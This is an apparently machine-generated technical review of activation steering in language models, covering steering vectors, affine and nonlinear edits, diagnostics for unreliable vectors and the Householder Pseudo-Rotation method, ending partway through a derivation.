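# Nonlinear activation steering with Householder reflections and other learned transformations, and its sensitivity to training and hyperparameters

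## What activation steering changes, and what makes it nonlinear

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. The most common method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state at a chosen layer, making its text, for example, more cheerful or less flattering. Nonlinear steering replaces that addition with an edit that depends on the internal state. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) introduced an early example, HPR, which moves some internal states across a boundary and leaves the rest unchanged.

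*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists deception and a willingness to cause harm among the behaviours that language models pick up from their training data. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Steering leaves the weights frozen and applies a small, separate edit, so an operator can strengthen the edit, weaken it, or remove it to restore the original model.

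### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In symbols, a layer takes a vector h and computes

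r = h + Attention(N(h)), then h′ = r + MLP(N(r)),

where N is a normalisation step that rescales its input to a standard size. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation, written a, is the vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The individual coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream along with the matrices that use it would not change the model's behavior. A "dimension" of an activation can therefore mean a stored coordinate or the component along any other direction. The residual stream's additive structure also helps explain why steering works, since whatever an engineer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

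The norm of an activation, ‖a‖, is its length. Pham and Nguyen found that activations within one layer tend to have roughly the same norm, and they argue that a method that disrupts this consistency risks producing gibberish. Adding a vector αv generally changes the norm, since ‖a + αv‖² equals ‖a‖² + 2α(a·v) + α²‖v‖², and the last term dominates as α grows.

### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

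Suppose the aim is a more cheerful model. The engineer collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer. The average over the wanted examples minus the average over the unwanted ones is the difference in means, v = μ₊ − μ₋. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, had a model write 500 responses under an instruction to display a trait and averaged the activations over the tokens of each response. They then subtracted the average for 500 other responses, which either showed the opposite trait or started from an empty prompt. The edit is

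f(a) = a + αv,

where α is the steering strength. Some engineers apply it at every token position, others only at the last token of the prompt.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason for preferring this vector to others. Their data pair an activation h₊ from a wanted answer with an activation h₋ from an unwanted answer to the same question. They look for the single v that minimises the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊. Setting the derivative of E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² to zero gives v = E[h₊ − h₋], the difference in means. In their multiple-choice tests on a Llama chat model, this vector beat vectors built in three other ways on all seven behaviours. On corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, it reached 90% accuracy, against 82% for the runner-up, a vector taken from a classifier's weights. The theorem concerns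 an average, and Im and Li note that it guarantees nothing for any single example.

The formula doesn't specify α or the layer. These are hyperparameters, settings chosen before or outside training. Researchers normally choose them by trying several values on a validation set, which is separate from both the data used to compute v and the test data used for the final score. Choosing them on the test data would make the method look better than it is. Im and Li used a validation set to try six strengths between 0.5 and 3.

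Even a well-chosen strength makes the model's predictions less accurate overall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model that a small push in either direction along v raises overall prediction error in proportion to α², and they measured the same U-shaped curve in the real models they tested.

### Three classes of edit

This edit differs from more elaborate ones in its displacement, f(a) − a, where a is the old activation and f(a) is the new one.

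| Displacement | Example | Formula for f(a) − a |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | steering vector | αv |
| Linear in a | projection | −(v·a)v, with v of length 1 |
| Linear in a | Householder reflection | −2(u·a)u, with u of length 1 |
| Nonlinear in a | gated steering vector | αg(a)v |
| Nonlinear in a | step along the gradient of a learned loss L | −α∇L(a) |

Researchers call the edit in the first row linear steering, after the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Mathematically, the edit is a translation, not a linear map. A linear map satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so it sends zero to zero, while adding αv sends zero to αv.

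A projection removes the activation's component along v, so activations with a large component move far and those with none don't move. *Angular Steering* (2025) calls this operation directional ablation and treats it and plain addition as the two popular ways to steer. A Householder reflection subtracts the same component twice, which reflects the activation across the hyperplane perpendicular to u, the unit vector along v. With u = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) goes to (−3, 4), and its norm stays 5. A single reflection multiplies every activation by the same matrix, I − 2uuᵀ, so it is a linear map in the strict sense, unlike the addition called "linear steering".

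An affine edit, Wa + b, combines a linear map with a translation. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, among affine edits that move the average of the unwanted activations onto the average of the wanted ones, translation by the difference in means changes the activations least in mean squared distance. A matrix becomes necessary once the edit must also match the spread of the two groups. The paper's edits apply only to the unwanted group, so strictly speaking the activations must be classified first.

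A reflection by itself does not separate activations that need changing from those that don't. The mirror that sends (−3, 4) to (3, 4) also sends (3, 4) to (−3, 4), so if the wanted activations lie on the positive side, it moves them to the unwanted side while correcting the others. A usable method needs a gate, the part of an edit that determines whether a given activation changes at all. The gate often relies on a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations that computes a weighted sum θ·a and uses its sign to pick a class. When the probe has no constant term, its boundary passes through the origin and can also serve as the mirror.

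When the gate is combined with the reflection, the edit reflects an activation only if u·a is negative. In the example, this replaces the first coordinate a₁ with its absolute value |a₁|, which is not a linear function: (3, 4) and (−3, −4) sum to zero, so a linear edit would give results that also sum to zero, but the edited versions, (3, 4) and (3, −4), sum to (6, 0). The reflection itself is linear, so the nonlinearity of Householder methods comes from additions like this gate and, in HPR, also from a small neural network that predicts an angle for each activation.

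*GAPS* (2026) describes a general form of gate, in which a number g(a) between 0 and 1 scales the push at each token. A hard threshold is the extreme case. Other nonlinear edits have no gate. K-Steer, one of the baselines in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), trains a nonlinear classifier and moves each activation down the gradient of a loss, so the push varies in direction as well as size. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that moves the activation in several small steps. If the network's output is constant, the method reduces to an ordinary steering vector.

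A steering method's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it is linear. Jin and colleagues classify affine maps as "nonlinear" interventions, and a "rotation" can be linear, because turning every activation by the same angle in the same plane is a linear map. Conversely, one popular refinement of "linear" steering is nonlinear. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several methods that add a vector and then rescale the result to a normal length, and the rescaling factor depends nonlinearly on the activation a.

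### When one coordinate depends on another

The main argument for letting the displacement depend on the activation a is that its dimensions may interact, meaning that the right edit to one dimension depends on the value of another.

In an invented example, a₁ is +1 for factual text and −1 for fiction, and a₂ measures how much the text hedges. Someone wants more hedging in factual text only, so a₂ should rise by 2 when a₁ is +1 and stay the same when a₁ is −1. If the training pairs contain both kinds of text equally often, adding the difference in means raises a₂ by 1 everywhere, which is half the intended increase for factual text and an unwanted increase for fiction.

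The Jacobian of an edit f has entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂aⱼ, which measure how much coordinate i of the edited activation changes when coordinate j of the original changes slightly. For f(a) = a + αv, the Jacobian is the identity matrix for every a, v and α, because αv is constant. Its off-diagonal entries are zero, so a₁ has no effect on the edited value of a₂. More data or a different strength would not change this, and neither would a change of basis, because the identity matrix is the same in every basis.

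Interaction between coordinates does not require a nonlinear edit. In the case above, an affine edit that adds 1 + a₁ to the hedging coordinate is enough, and its Jacobian has a single off-diagonal entry. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real example from language models, where the seven weekdays lie on a circle and the step from Monday to Tuesday needs a different displacement from the step from Thursday to Friday. If the days are evenly spaced, these two displacements point about 154 degrees apart. The seven one-day steps sum to zero, so a difference-in-means vector for "the next day" would be zero, but a fixed rotation by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next. This rotation is a linear map if the circle is centred on the origin and an affine one otherwise.

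A nonlinear edit is needed when no single matrix can produce the right change. Suppose a₁ is +1 for a plain question and −1 for a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), a₂ is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and a₃ pushes the answer towards "yes". The truthful answer is "yes" when a₁ and a₂ are equal and "no" when they differ, so the right push on a₃ is the product a₁a₂. If the four combinations are equally common, the best affine approximation to that product, in squared error, is zero, so neither a steering vector nor a matrix improves on leaving a₃ unchanged.

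An edit can also be nonlinear without handling interactions between coordinates. One gate in *GAPS* changes a coordinate only when that coordinate's own value is more typical of the unwanted examples than of the wanted ones, so the value of one coordinate doesn't affect how much another changes. When the gate depends on the whole activation, as in f(a) = a + αg(a)v, it adds the term αvᵢ ∂g/∂aⱼ to entry (i, j) of the Jacobian. With a hard threshold, these terms are zero on both sides of the boundary, and the displacement depends on the activation only through the jump between the two sides. Detecting this dependence requires comparing displacements across the threshold, because the Jacobian at a single activation doesn't show it.

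### What the later layers add

The Jacobian argument limits only the edit itself, and later layers still process the edited activation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, treat everything after the edited layer as one function G with Jacobian J_G. To first order, adding a small constant shift b to an activation a changes the output by J_G(a)b. The shift is the same for every input, but J_G(a) generally varies because G contains attention, normalisation and MLPs. The first-order output change therefore differs between two inputs with activations a and a′ whenever (J_G(a) − J_G(a′))b is not zero.

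Their experiments suggest that a constant shift can accomplish a lot. They trained one constant vector per layer, with the model's weights frozen, on tasks such as repeating the input or returning its last word, where the correct output changes with the input. Across 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.87 out of 1 on these copying tasks. The models could already copy text, and the constant shift was enough to trigger this. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the same kind of vector matched LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns small changes to the weight matrices, with a mean accuracy of 0.746 against 0.745. However, the results depend heavily on how the vector is obtained. On the copying tasks, the best of three vectors computed from activations, including the difference in means, scored 0.10.

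So a translation can produce input-dependent behaviour, but all of the dependence comes from the frozen layers, and an engineer has little control over it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that tiny changes to a steering vector along certain directions can cause large shifts in behaviour that vary by input. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows without limit, normalisation leaves only the direction of v, so the model's next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

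## Checking whether one fixed direction is enough

A nonlinear edit needs more training and hyperparameters than a steering vector, so an engineer should first find out whether the vector fails and why. The vector may point in the wrong direction, one strength may not suit every input, or the right edit may depend on how several activation coordinates combine. These problems need different fixes, and a low average score doesn't show which one is present.

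### Four points that no translation can fix

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and an activation is wanted when its coordinates are equal. The wanted activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unwanted ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and adding it at any steering strength leaves the activations unchanged.

No other vector works either. Moving (1, −1) to a wanted point requires adding (0, 2) or (−2, 0), while moving (−1, 1) to a wanted point requires adding (0, −2) or (2, 0), so no single vector does both. For example, adding (0, 2) moves (1, −1) to the wanted point (1, 1), but it also moves (−1, 1) to (−1, 3) and pushes (1, 1) itself to (1, 3).

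Multiple-choice tests of steering have the same structure. Let a₁ be +1 if A is the wanted answer and −1 if B is, and let a₂ be +1 if the model picks A and −1 if it picks B. The model gives the wanted answer exactly when a₁ and a₂ are equal. If an activation held only these two facts, and A and B were the wanted answer equally often, the difference in means would be zero. The difference can be useful only if the model also represents whether it picked the wanted answer (something like the product a₁a₂) along a separate direction.

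A linear probe also does badly on these points, classifying at most three of the four correctly. Without a constant term, it gets exactly two right, because each group consists of a point and its negative.

Although no translation works for all four points, the example doesn't require a nonlinear edit. The linear map (a₁, a₂) → (a₁, a₁) leaves both wanted points unchanged and sends both unwanted points to wanted ones. Its displacement, (0, a₁ − a₂), is linear in the activation. However, the map overwrites a₂, destroying any other information that coordinate held.

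With real data, the difference in means is rarely exactly zero, even when the true means are equal. Averages over finite samples differ by chance, so the engineer gets a short vector in an arbitrary direction. Scaling this vector to unit length would hide how small the difference was.

### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of this kind in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The study used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun took 250 questions, appended the matching answer and then the non-matching one, and recorded the activations at layer 13 of 32. The average difference became the steering vector. Braun then added it at strength 1 on 500 other questions and measured the change in

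m = logit(matching answer) − logit(non-matching answer),

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities.

The vectors raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. The share of questions on which m fell ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was around half on the six least steerable datasets.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted these failures. Write Δᵢ for the difference between the two activations of pair i, and s for the average of all the Δᵢ, which is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between Δᵢ and s, where a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The other measurement, the discriminability index, projects all activations onto the line through the two group means and computes

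d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the projected means and σ₊² and σ₋² the projected variances. Higher agreement and higher d′ both went with larger average effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way, and the rank correlations were statistically significant.

Braun also divided the average length of the Δᵢ by the length of s. This ratio is 1 when all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the Δᵢ have the same length, the ratio is the reciprocal of their average cosine with s, so even in the most steerable datasets a typical Δᵢ points about 60 degrees away from s. In the four-point example, pairing points that share a₁ gives the differences (0, 2) and (0, −2), which cancel completely.

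The lengths of the differences varied by similar relative amounts in steerable and unsteerable datasets, and Braun concludes that inconsistent direction causes the unreliability, not inconsistent magnitude. That inference is a little hasty, because the length of a training difference needn't equal the strength that a new question requires. The wrong-way questions are better evidence for the conclusion. For small α, adding αs changes m by roughly α(g·s), where g is the gradient of m at that activation. If g·s is negative, every small positive α lowers m, so tuning a small positive strength cannot fix the problem. The average effect is harder to interpret because Braun added the raw vector, which cancellation shortens, so a weak effect at strength 1 may partly reflect the vector's short length.

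Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type.

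Braun then trained two kinds of linear classifier on each dataset. They separated the groups almost perfectly, even where the groups overlapped along s. This is weak evidence that a better direction was available, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used for training, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than points, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, including a random one. A repeat of this check would need to score the classifiers on held-out activations.

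Braun's explanation is that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours. However, the thesis didn't test a more complex edit, and its results are correlations from one model. A shorter account of the same work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), leaves open whether the predictors apply to methods that use matrices.

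Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of wanted activations + total variance of unwanted activations).

Its correlation with steerability, defined as the slope of m against steering strength, was 0.76, and controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered it only to 0.74. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates the pair differences occupy, was a weak predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39 in individual models. So pair differences that spread over many dimensions are not, on their own, evidence that steering will work poorly.

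To see what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known behaviour direction plus a random selection of unrelated features. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the known direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But these activations were built to contain a true direction, so a low ratio can only mean that the vector missed it. In a real model, there may be no single direction to find. The four-point example has a ratio of zero even though its pattern is regular. A low ratio predicts that a steering vector will fail, but it doesn't show what would work instead.

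### Whether activations lie on a curved surface

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that fixed vectors fail because activations lie on curved surfaces, so a straight push moves them out of the region the model normally uses. They tested this before building their own nonlinear method, which steers in a transformed space.

They collected activations from one layer and trained several variational autoencoders on them. An autoencoder compresses each activation into a short code z and has a decoder f that turns the code back into an activation. As the code moves along a path, the decoded activation traces a path on a surface, and the decoder's Jacobian J gives the length of that path through the matrix JᵀJ. The researchers averaged this matrix over the autoencoders and searched for the shortest path between two codes, called the geodesic. Their distortion ratio is

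R = geodesic length / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

Raval and colleagues computed this ratio for 500 random pairs of activations for each of four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility. Many pairs had ratios well above 1, and the distributions differed between concepts. The researchers take this as evidence against a flat geometry.

However, the ratio doesn't isolate curvature. Its numerator is a length in activation space and its denominator is a distance between codes, and the two have different scales. For example, the decoder f(z) = 5z has a flat surface, but R is 5 because codes one unit apart decode to activations five units apart. A wide spread of ratios doesn't prove curvature either, since a flat decoder that stretches one code direction by 2 and another by 6 would produce ratios from 2 to 6. Averaging over autoencoders further complicates the ratio by lengthening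 paths through regions where the decoders disagree. Dividing instead by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the decoded activations, would remove the scale problem.

In another experiment, more relevant to engineers, they sorted the unwanted corrigibility activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster using the wanted activations paired with it. The cluster vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and fell into distinct groups, as an interaction would produce.

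Part of this pattern could be an artefact. If an unwanted activation lies far to one side by chance, its wanted partner will usually lie nearer the centre, so the difference between them points back towards the centre. Clusters on opposite sides would then get opposing vectors even if one direction suited every input. The decisive test is whether each cluster's vector steers new members of that cluster better than the overall vector does. Corrigibility was also the one multiple-choice behaviour on this model where a fixed vector beat Curveball, which fits poorly with the curvature argument.

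### Evidence that the layers are nearly linear

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) makes the strongest case for simpler edits, by examining the layers rather than the activations. If a layer were exactly affine, its Jacobian would be the same at every activation, and adding a given vector would change the layer's output in the same way for every input.

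For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, 50 Jacobians were computed at the activations of different prompts and compared in pairs. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the strongest output directions of two Jacobians align. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts on a common topic, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle. Random matrices served as a baseline for alignment by chance.

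The score compares the output directions of two Jacobians but not the input directions that produce them, which also matter for steering. A Jacobian J and its negative −J would score a perfect 1, even though the same change to the input would have opposite effects on the output. The evidence is also weakest in the middle layers, where engineers often steer.

The steering results don't depend on that score, and they are impressive. Skifstad and colleagues borrowed a standard tool from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. They treated the layers as successive time steps and approximated each layer by its Jacobian at the average wanted activation. The regulator then chooses edits that keep two costs low: the squared distance from a target and the squared size of the edits. The calculation runs once, before any text generation, and produces a fixed matrix K for each layer. The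 edit is

f(a) = a + (β* − v·a)Kv,

where v is the difference in means scaled to length 1 and β* is the target value of v·a. The push always lies along the fixed direction Kv. Its strength shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target and changes sign beyond it. The displacement is affine in a, so this edit is not nonlinear, even though it responds to each input.

The table gives results before and after steering. The toxicity test used prompts that models tend to continue with toxic text. The truthfulness test used questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

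| Model | Toxic outputs | Truthfulness score | MMLU with truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

The regulator cut toxic outputs by a factor of 17 to 43. Ordinary vector addition also cut toxicity, to between 0.16% and 1.10% on the three smaller models, but it lowered their MMLU scores by roughly 18 percentage points. The regulator left MMLU scores almost unchanged in the toxicity test. However, its text became less natural on Gemma, where perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 8.95 to 12.26. Truthfulness steering lowered the two Qwen models' MMLU scores by about seven points.

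The regulator also beat ODESteer, a baseline that moves activations by following a differential equation, on both main measures for the three models where the researchers tested the two methods. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the regulator scored 76.3 on truthfulness and ODESteer scored 71.6, although ODESteer kept MMLU at 78.1%.

A simpler controller used the same target β* but no Jacobians. On Llama-3-8B it scored 63.0 for truthfulness, compared with the regulator's 63.6, and on Qwen-2.5-14B it scored 61.5, compared with 76.3. So feedback from the activation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Llama and about a third of it on Qwen.

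### How linear layers and curved data fit together

Local linearity is compatible with global curvature because a layer can apply a locally linear function to a curved set of activations. For example, a linear layer can map activations on a circle to activations on an ellipse.

The size of the step also matters. On a circle of radius 1, a push of length 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 outside the circle, while a push of length 1 ends 0.41 outside. A steering vector can therefore work well on curved data at low strength and fail at a higher strength. The regulator has a similar limit. In the analysis by Skifstad and colleagues, the bound on the linearisation error grows with the square of the distance from the activation where they computed the Jacobian.

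Braun's data also show that the later layers cannot be close to a single affine map shared by all prompts. If they were, a fixed vector would change logit(A) − logit(B) by the same amount on every question, and half the questions in a balanced test would move away from the wanted answer. On the most steerable dataset only 3% did, so the later layers must have turned the same shift into a preference for A on some questions and for B on others. On the least steerable datasets, about half the questions moved the wrong way, and the results look much more like those of an affine map.

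Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, report results that fit both findings. They moved activations around circles and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Activations from real text sat in separate basins, regions where the layers squeeze nearby points together, with barriers between them where the layers spread nearby points apart. Artificial activations with matching statistics mostly shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished pairs of real activations from pairs of artificial ones with 94% to nearly 100% reliability, depending on the model. A linear approximation could therefore hold well inside a basin and break down at its edge.

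On this account, a steering vector works by moving an activation across a barrier, and the distance to the barrier differs between inputs. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering a model from English to Chinese along a fixed direction, choosing the strength for each input so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength.

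### Keeping the direction and varying the strength

A model can also learn how hard to push. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, call their method CLAS. At each layer it computes

f(a) = a + (c·[a, 1])d,

where d is a fixed direction of length 1 and [a, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended. The sensing vector c determines the strength, which can be positive, negative or zero. If all entries of c except the last are zero, the method reduces to a steering vector with one fixed strength per layer.

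The direction comes from a probe or from the difference in means, using up to 200 labelled prompts. Hsu and colleagues started c at zero and trained it by gradient descent on ten prompts paired with good completions, keeping the model frozen. The loss was the negative log-probability of each token in the completion, as is usual for language models. Training c replaces the search over strengths, in which the model generates text at every candidate value and a judge scores it.

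CLAS can solve the four-point example. With d = (0, 1) and c = (1, −1, 0), the strength is a₁ − a₂. Both wanted points get a strength of zero. The point (1, −1) gets +2 and moves to (1, 1), and (−1, 1) gets −2 and moves to (−1, −1). The edit is affine in a, like the regulator's, but it can measure along one direction and push along another. The engineer still has to find d, which the difference in means can't supply here.

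The tests covered 11 tasks with 50 prompts each, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and positive sentiment, on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. CLAS had a higher average score than fixed-strength steering for every model and all three ways of finding d. It also matched or exceeded two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, when all three had little data. In one demonstration, CLAS made one field of a structured document more positive and another more negative within a single response, which a fixed strength could not do.

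Only part of the gain comes from context. The fixed-strength baseline used a single α for all layers, chosen by search, whereas CLAS learned separate values for each layer by gradient descent. Training only the last entry of each c would show how much of the gain remains without dependence on the input.

Adaptive strength isn't enough by itself. Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a logistic probe, and it did no better than a fixed strength alone. They attribute this partly to the single scale that all its layers share. The probe's output is also always positive, so DSAS can't reverse the steering direction for some inputs, and the four-point example requires that reversal.

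On several tasks, CLAS worked even when d was a random direction, though usually less well, so success with CLAS is weak evidence that d represents the behaviour.

### Telling the three problems apart

The following tests are in increasing order of effort. They require examples that were not used in any fitting, and a separate score for each example, because the average can improve even when a third of the examples get worse.

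1. Compute the difference in means on two halves of the training pairs and compare the results. In Braun's experiments about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets. If the halves disagree, collect more pairs. If they still disagree, or the vector is much shorter than the typical pair difference, the pairs probably have no common direction.

2. Try a range of strengths on each held-out example, including very small and negative ones. If a small positive strength helps almost every example and only the best value differs, the problem is strength, and CLAS or a target such as β* is the natural remedy. If many examples get worse even at the smallest positive strength, changing the strength within the positive range won't help them.

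3. Train a constant vector by gradient descent on the desired outputs, with the model's weights frozen. This searches over translations instead of relying on averages. As the copying tasks of Gröger and colleagues showed, a trained vector can succeed where vectors computed from activations fail. If the trained vector repairs the examples that were getting worse, the original direction was wrong and a fixed vector is enough.

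4. If the trained vector fails too, split the examples by something known in advance, such as the topic, the wording or which letter marks the wanted answer. Train one vector per group and test every vector on every group. An interaction is likely if each vector helps its own group and does little or harm elsewhere. Random groups of the same sizes are a necessary control, since small samples produce different vectors by chance.

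5. Fit CLAS or another affine edit to all the groups together. If it does as well as the separate vectors, there is no need for a nonlinear edit. The four-point example ends here, because a strength of a₁ − a₂ replaces the two opposite vectors (0, 2) and (0, −2). The earlier case of true and false claims in plain and negated questions does not, because no affine edit can supply the right push.

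## Building an edit from a Householder reflection

For examples that defeat every affine edit, HPR combines a Householder reflection with a gate and a small network that predicts an angle.

Pham and Nguyen's method, HPR, builds on the fact that any two different vectors a₋ and a₊ of equal length are swapped by a reflection whose normal points along a₊ − a₋. If the wanted partner a₊ of every unwanted activation a₋ were known, a reflection could correct each one exactly. But the partner is unknown at run time, and a separate matrix for every activation would take too much GPU memory. HPR instead uses one reflection per layer and adjusts its result with a learned angle.

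### Training the probe and the angle network

Each training example is a question with a wanted and an unwanted answer. Pham and Nguyen run the model on the question followed by each of its answers and record the activations at the answer's tokens. They can store these activations once and then train HPR without keeping the model in memory, because the model's weights stay frozen.

Each layer gets a linear probe with a weight vector θ and no constant term:

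p(a) = sigmoid(θ·a), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p(a) is an estimated probability that a is wanted. The loss for one pair is

L_probe = −log p(a₊) − log(1 − p(a₋)).

The loss is small when p(a₊) is near 1 and p(a₋) is near 0. The reflection uses the boundary θ·a = 0, where p(a) = 1/2, as its mirror, and θ is normal to that boundary.

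Without the constant, the probe can't separate groups that differ only in length, because multiplying an activation by a positive number never changes the sign of θ·a. Forcing the boundary through the origin can also tilt its normal away from the difference in means. If the unwanted activations centre on (1, 5) and the wanted ones on (3, 5), the difference in means points along (1, 0), but a boundary through the origin and the midpoint (2, 5) has the normal (5, −2), about 22 degrees away. Reflecting (1, 5) across this boundary gives roughly (2.7, 4.3), which changes the second coordinate even though both groups have the same mean in that coordinate.

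The angle network is an MLP with four layers and one output:

γ₁(a) = π · sigmoid(MLP(a)).

Its output lies between 0 and π radians, or 0 and 180 degrees. For one pair, its loss is

L_angle = (γ₁(a₋) − ∠(a₋, a₊))² + γ₁(a₊)²,

where ∠(a₋, a₊) = arccos(a₋·a₊ / (‖a₋‖‖a₊‖)) is the angle between the two activations. The first term trains the network to predict how far an unwanted activation is from its partner. The second trains it to output zero for a wanted activation.

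Pham and Nguyen average both losses over pairs and token positions and minimise the sum, L_probe + L_angle. They call this joint training, but training the two parts separately would have the same minima, because the parts share no weights and neither loss depends on the other part's output. Neither loss measures how close the final edited activation comes to a₊.

Pairing tokens by position also adds noise to the target angles. The third token of a wrong answer is paired with the third token of a right one even if they are different words, so the angle between their activations partly reflects the difference in wording.

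### Computing the edited activation

Pham and Nguyen apply HPR at the five layers with the most accurate probes. At each of these layers, the edit has four steps:

1. Round p(a) to 0 or 1. If the result is 1, return a unchanged. This is the gate.
2. Otherwise, compute the reflection Ha, where H = I − 2θθᵀ/(θᵀθ).
3. Compute γ₂, the angle between a and Ha, and obtain γ₁ from the network.
4. Turn a towards Ha by the angle γ₁:

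â = (sin γ₁ / sin γ₂) Ha + (sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂) a.

With u = θ/‖θ‖, the reflection is Ha = a − 2(u·a)u, so an implementation can compute it with one dot product and one subtraction, without building the matrix H.

Pham and Nguyen derive the last formula from the law of sines. It returns a when γ₁ = 0 and Ha when γ₁ = γ₂. Every value in between gives a point on the arc from a to Ha, and larger values continue along the same circle, so the norm never changes.

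For example, take θ = (1, 0) and a = (−0.6, 0.8). The product θ·a is −0.6, so the gate lets the edit proceed. The reflection is Ha = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between a and Ha is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, which makes γ₂ about 73.7°. If the network outputs γ₁ = 100°, the sines of γ₁, γ₂ and γ₂ − γ₁ are about 0.985, 0.960 and −0.442, and

â ≈ 1.026 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.461 × (−0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.892, 0.452).

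The squares of these coordinates sum to 1, so the norm is still 1. Other angles give different results for the same activation:

| γ₁ | Edited activation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | (−0.120, 0.993) | still on the unwanted side |
| 73.7° | (0.600, 0.800) | the reflection |
| 100° | (0.892, 0.452) | past the reflection |
| 126.9° | (1, 0) | exactly along θ |
| 150° | (0.920, −0.393) | past θ |

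The edit crosses the boundary only if γ₁ is larger than γ₂/2, about 36.9° here. Neither training loss enforces this condition, so HPR can edit an activation and still leave it on the unwanted side. The probe's score peaks when the activation points along θ and falls if the rotation goes further.

### The same direction for every input

Substituting Ha = a − 2(u·a)u into the formula shows what kind of edit HPR makes. On the unwanted side, u·a equals −‖a‖ sin(γ₂/2), and standard trigonometric identities reduce the formula to

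â = [cos(γ₁ − γ₂/2) / cos(γ₂/2)] a + [‖a‖ sin γ₁ / cos(γ₂/2)] u.

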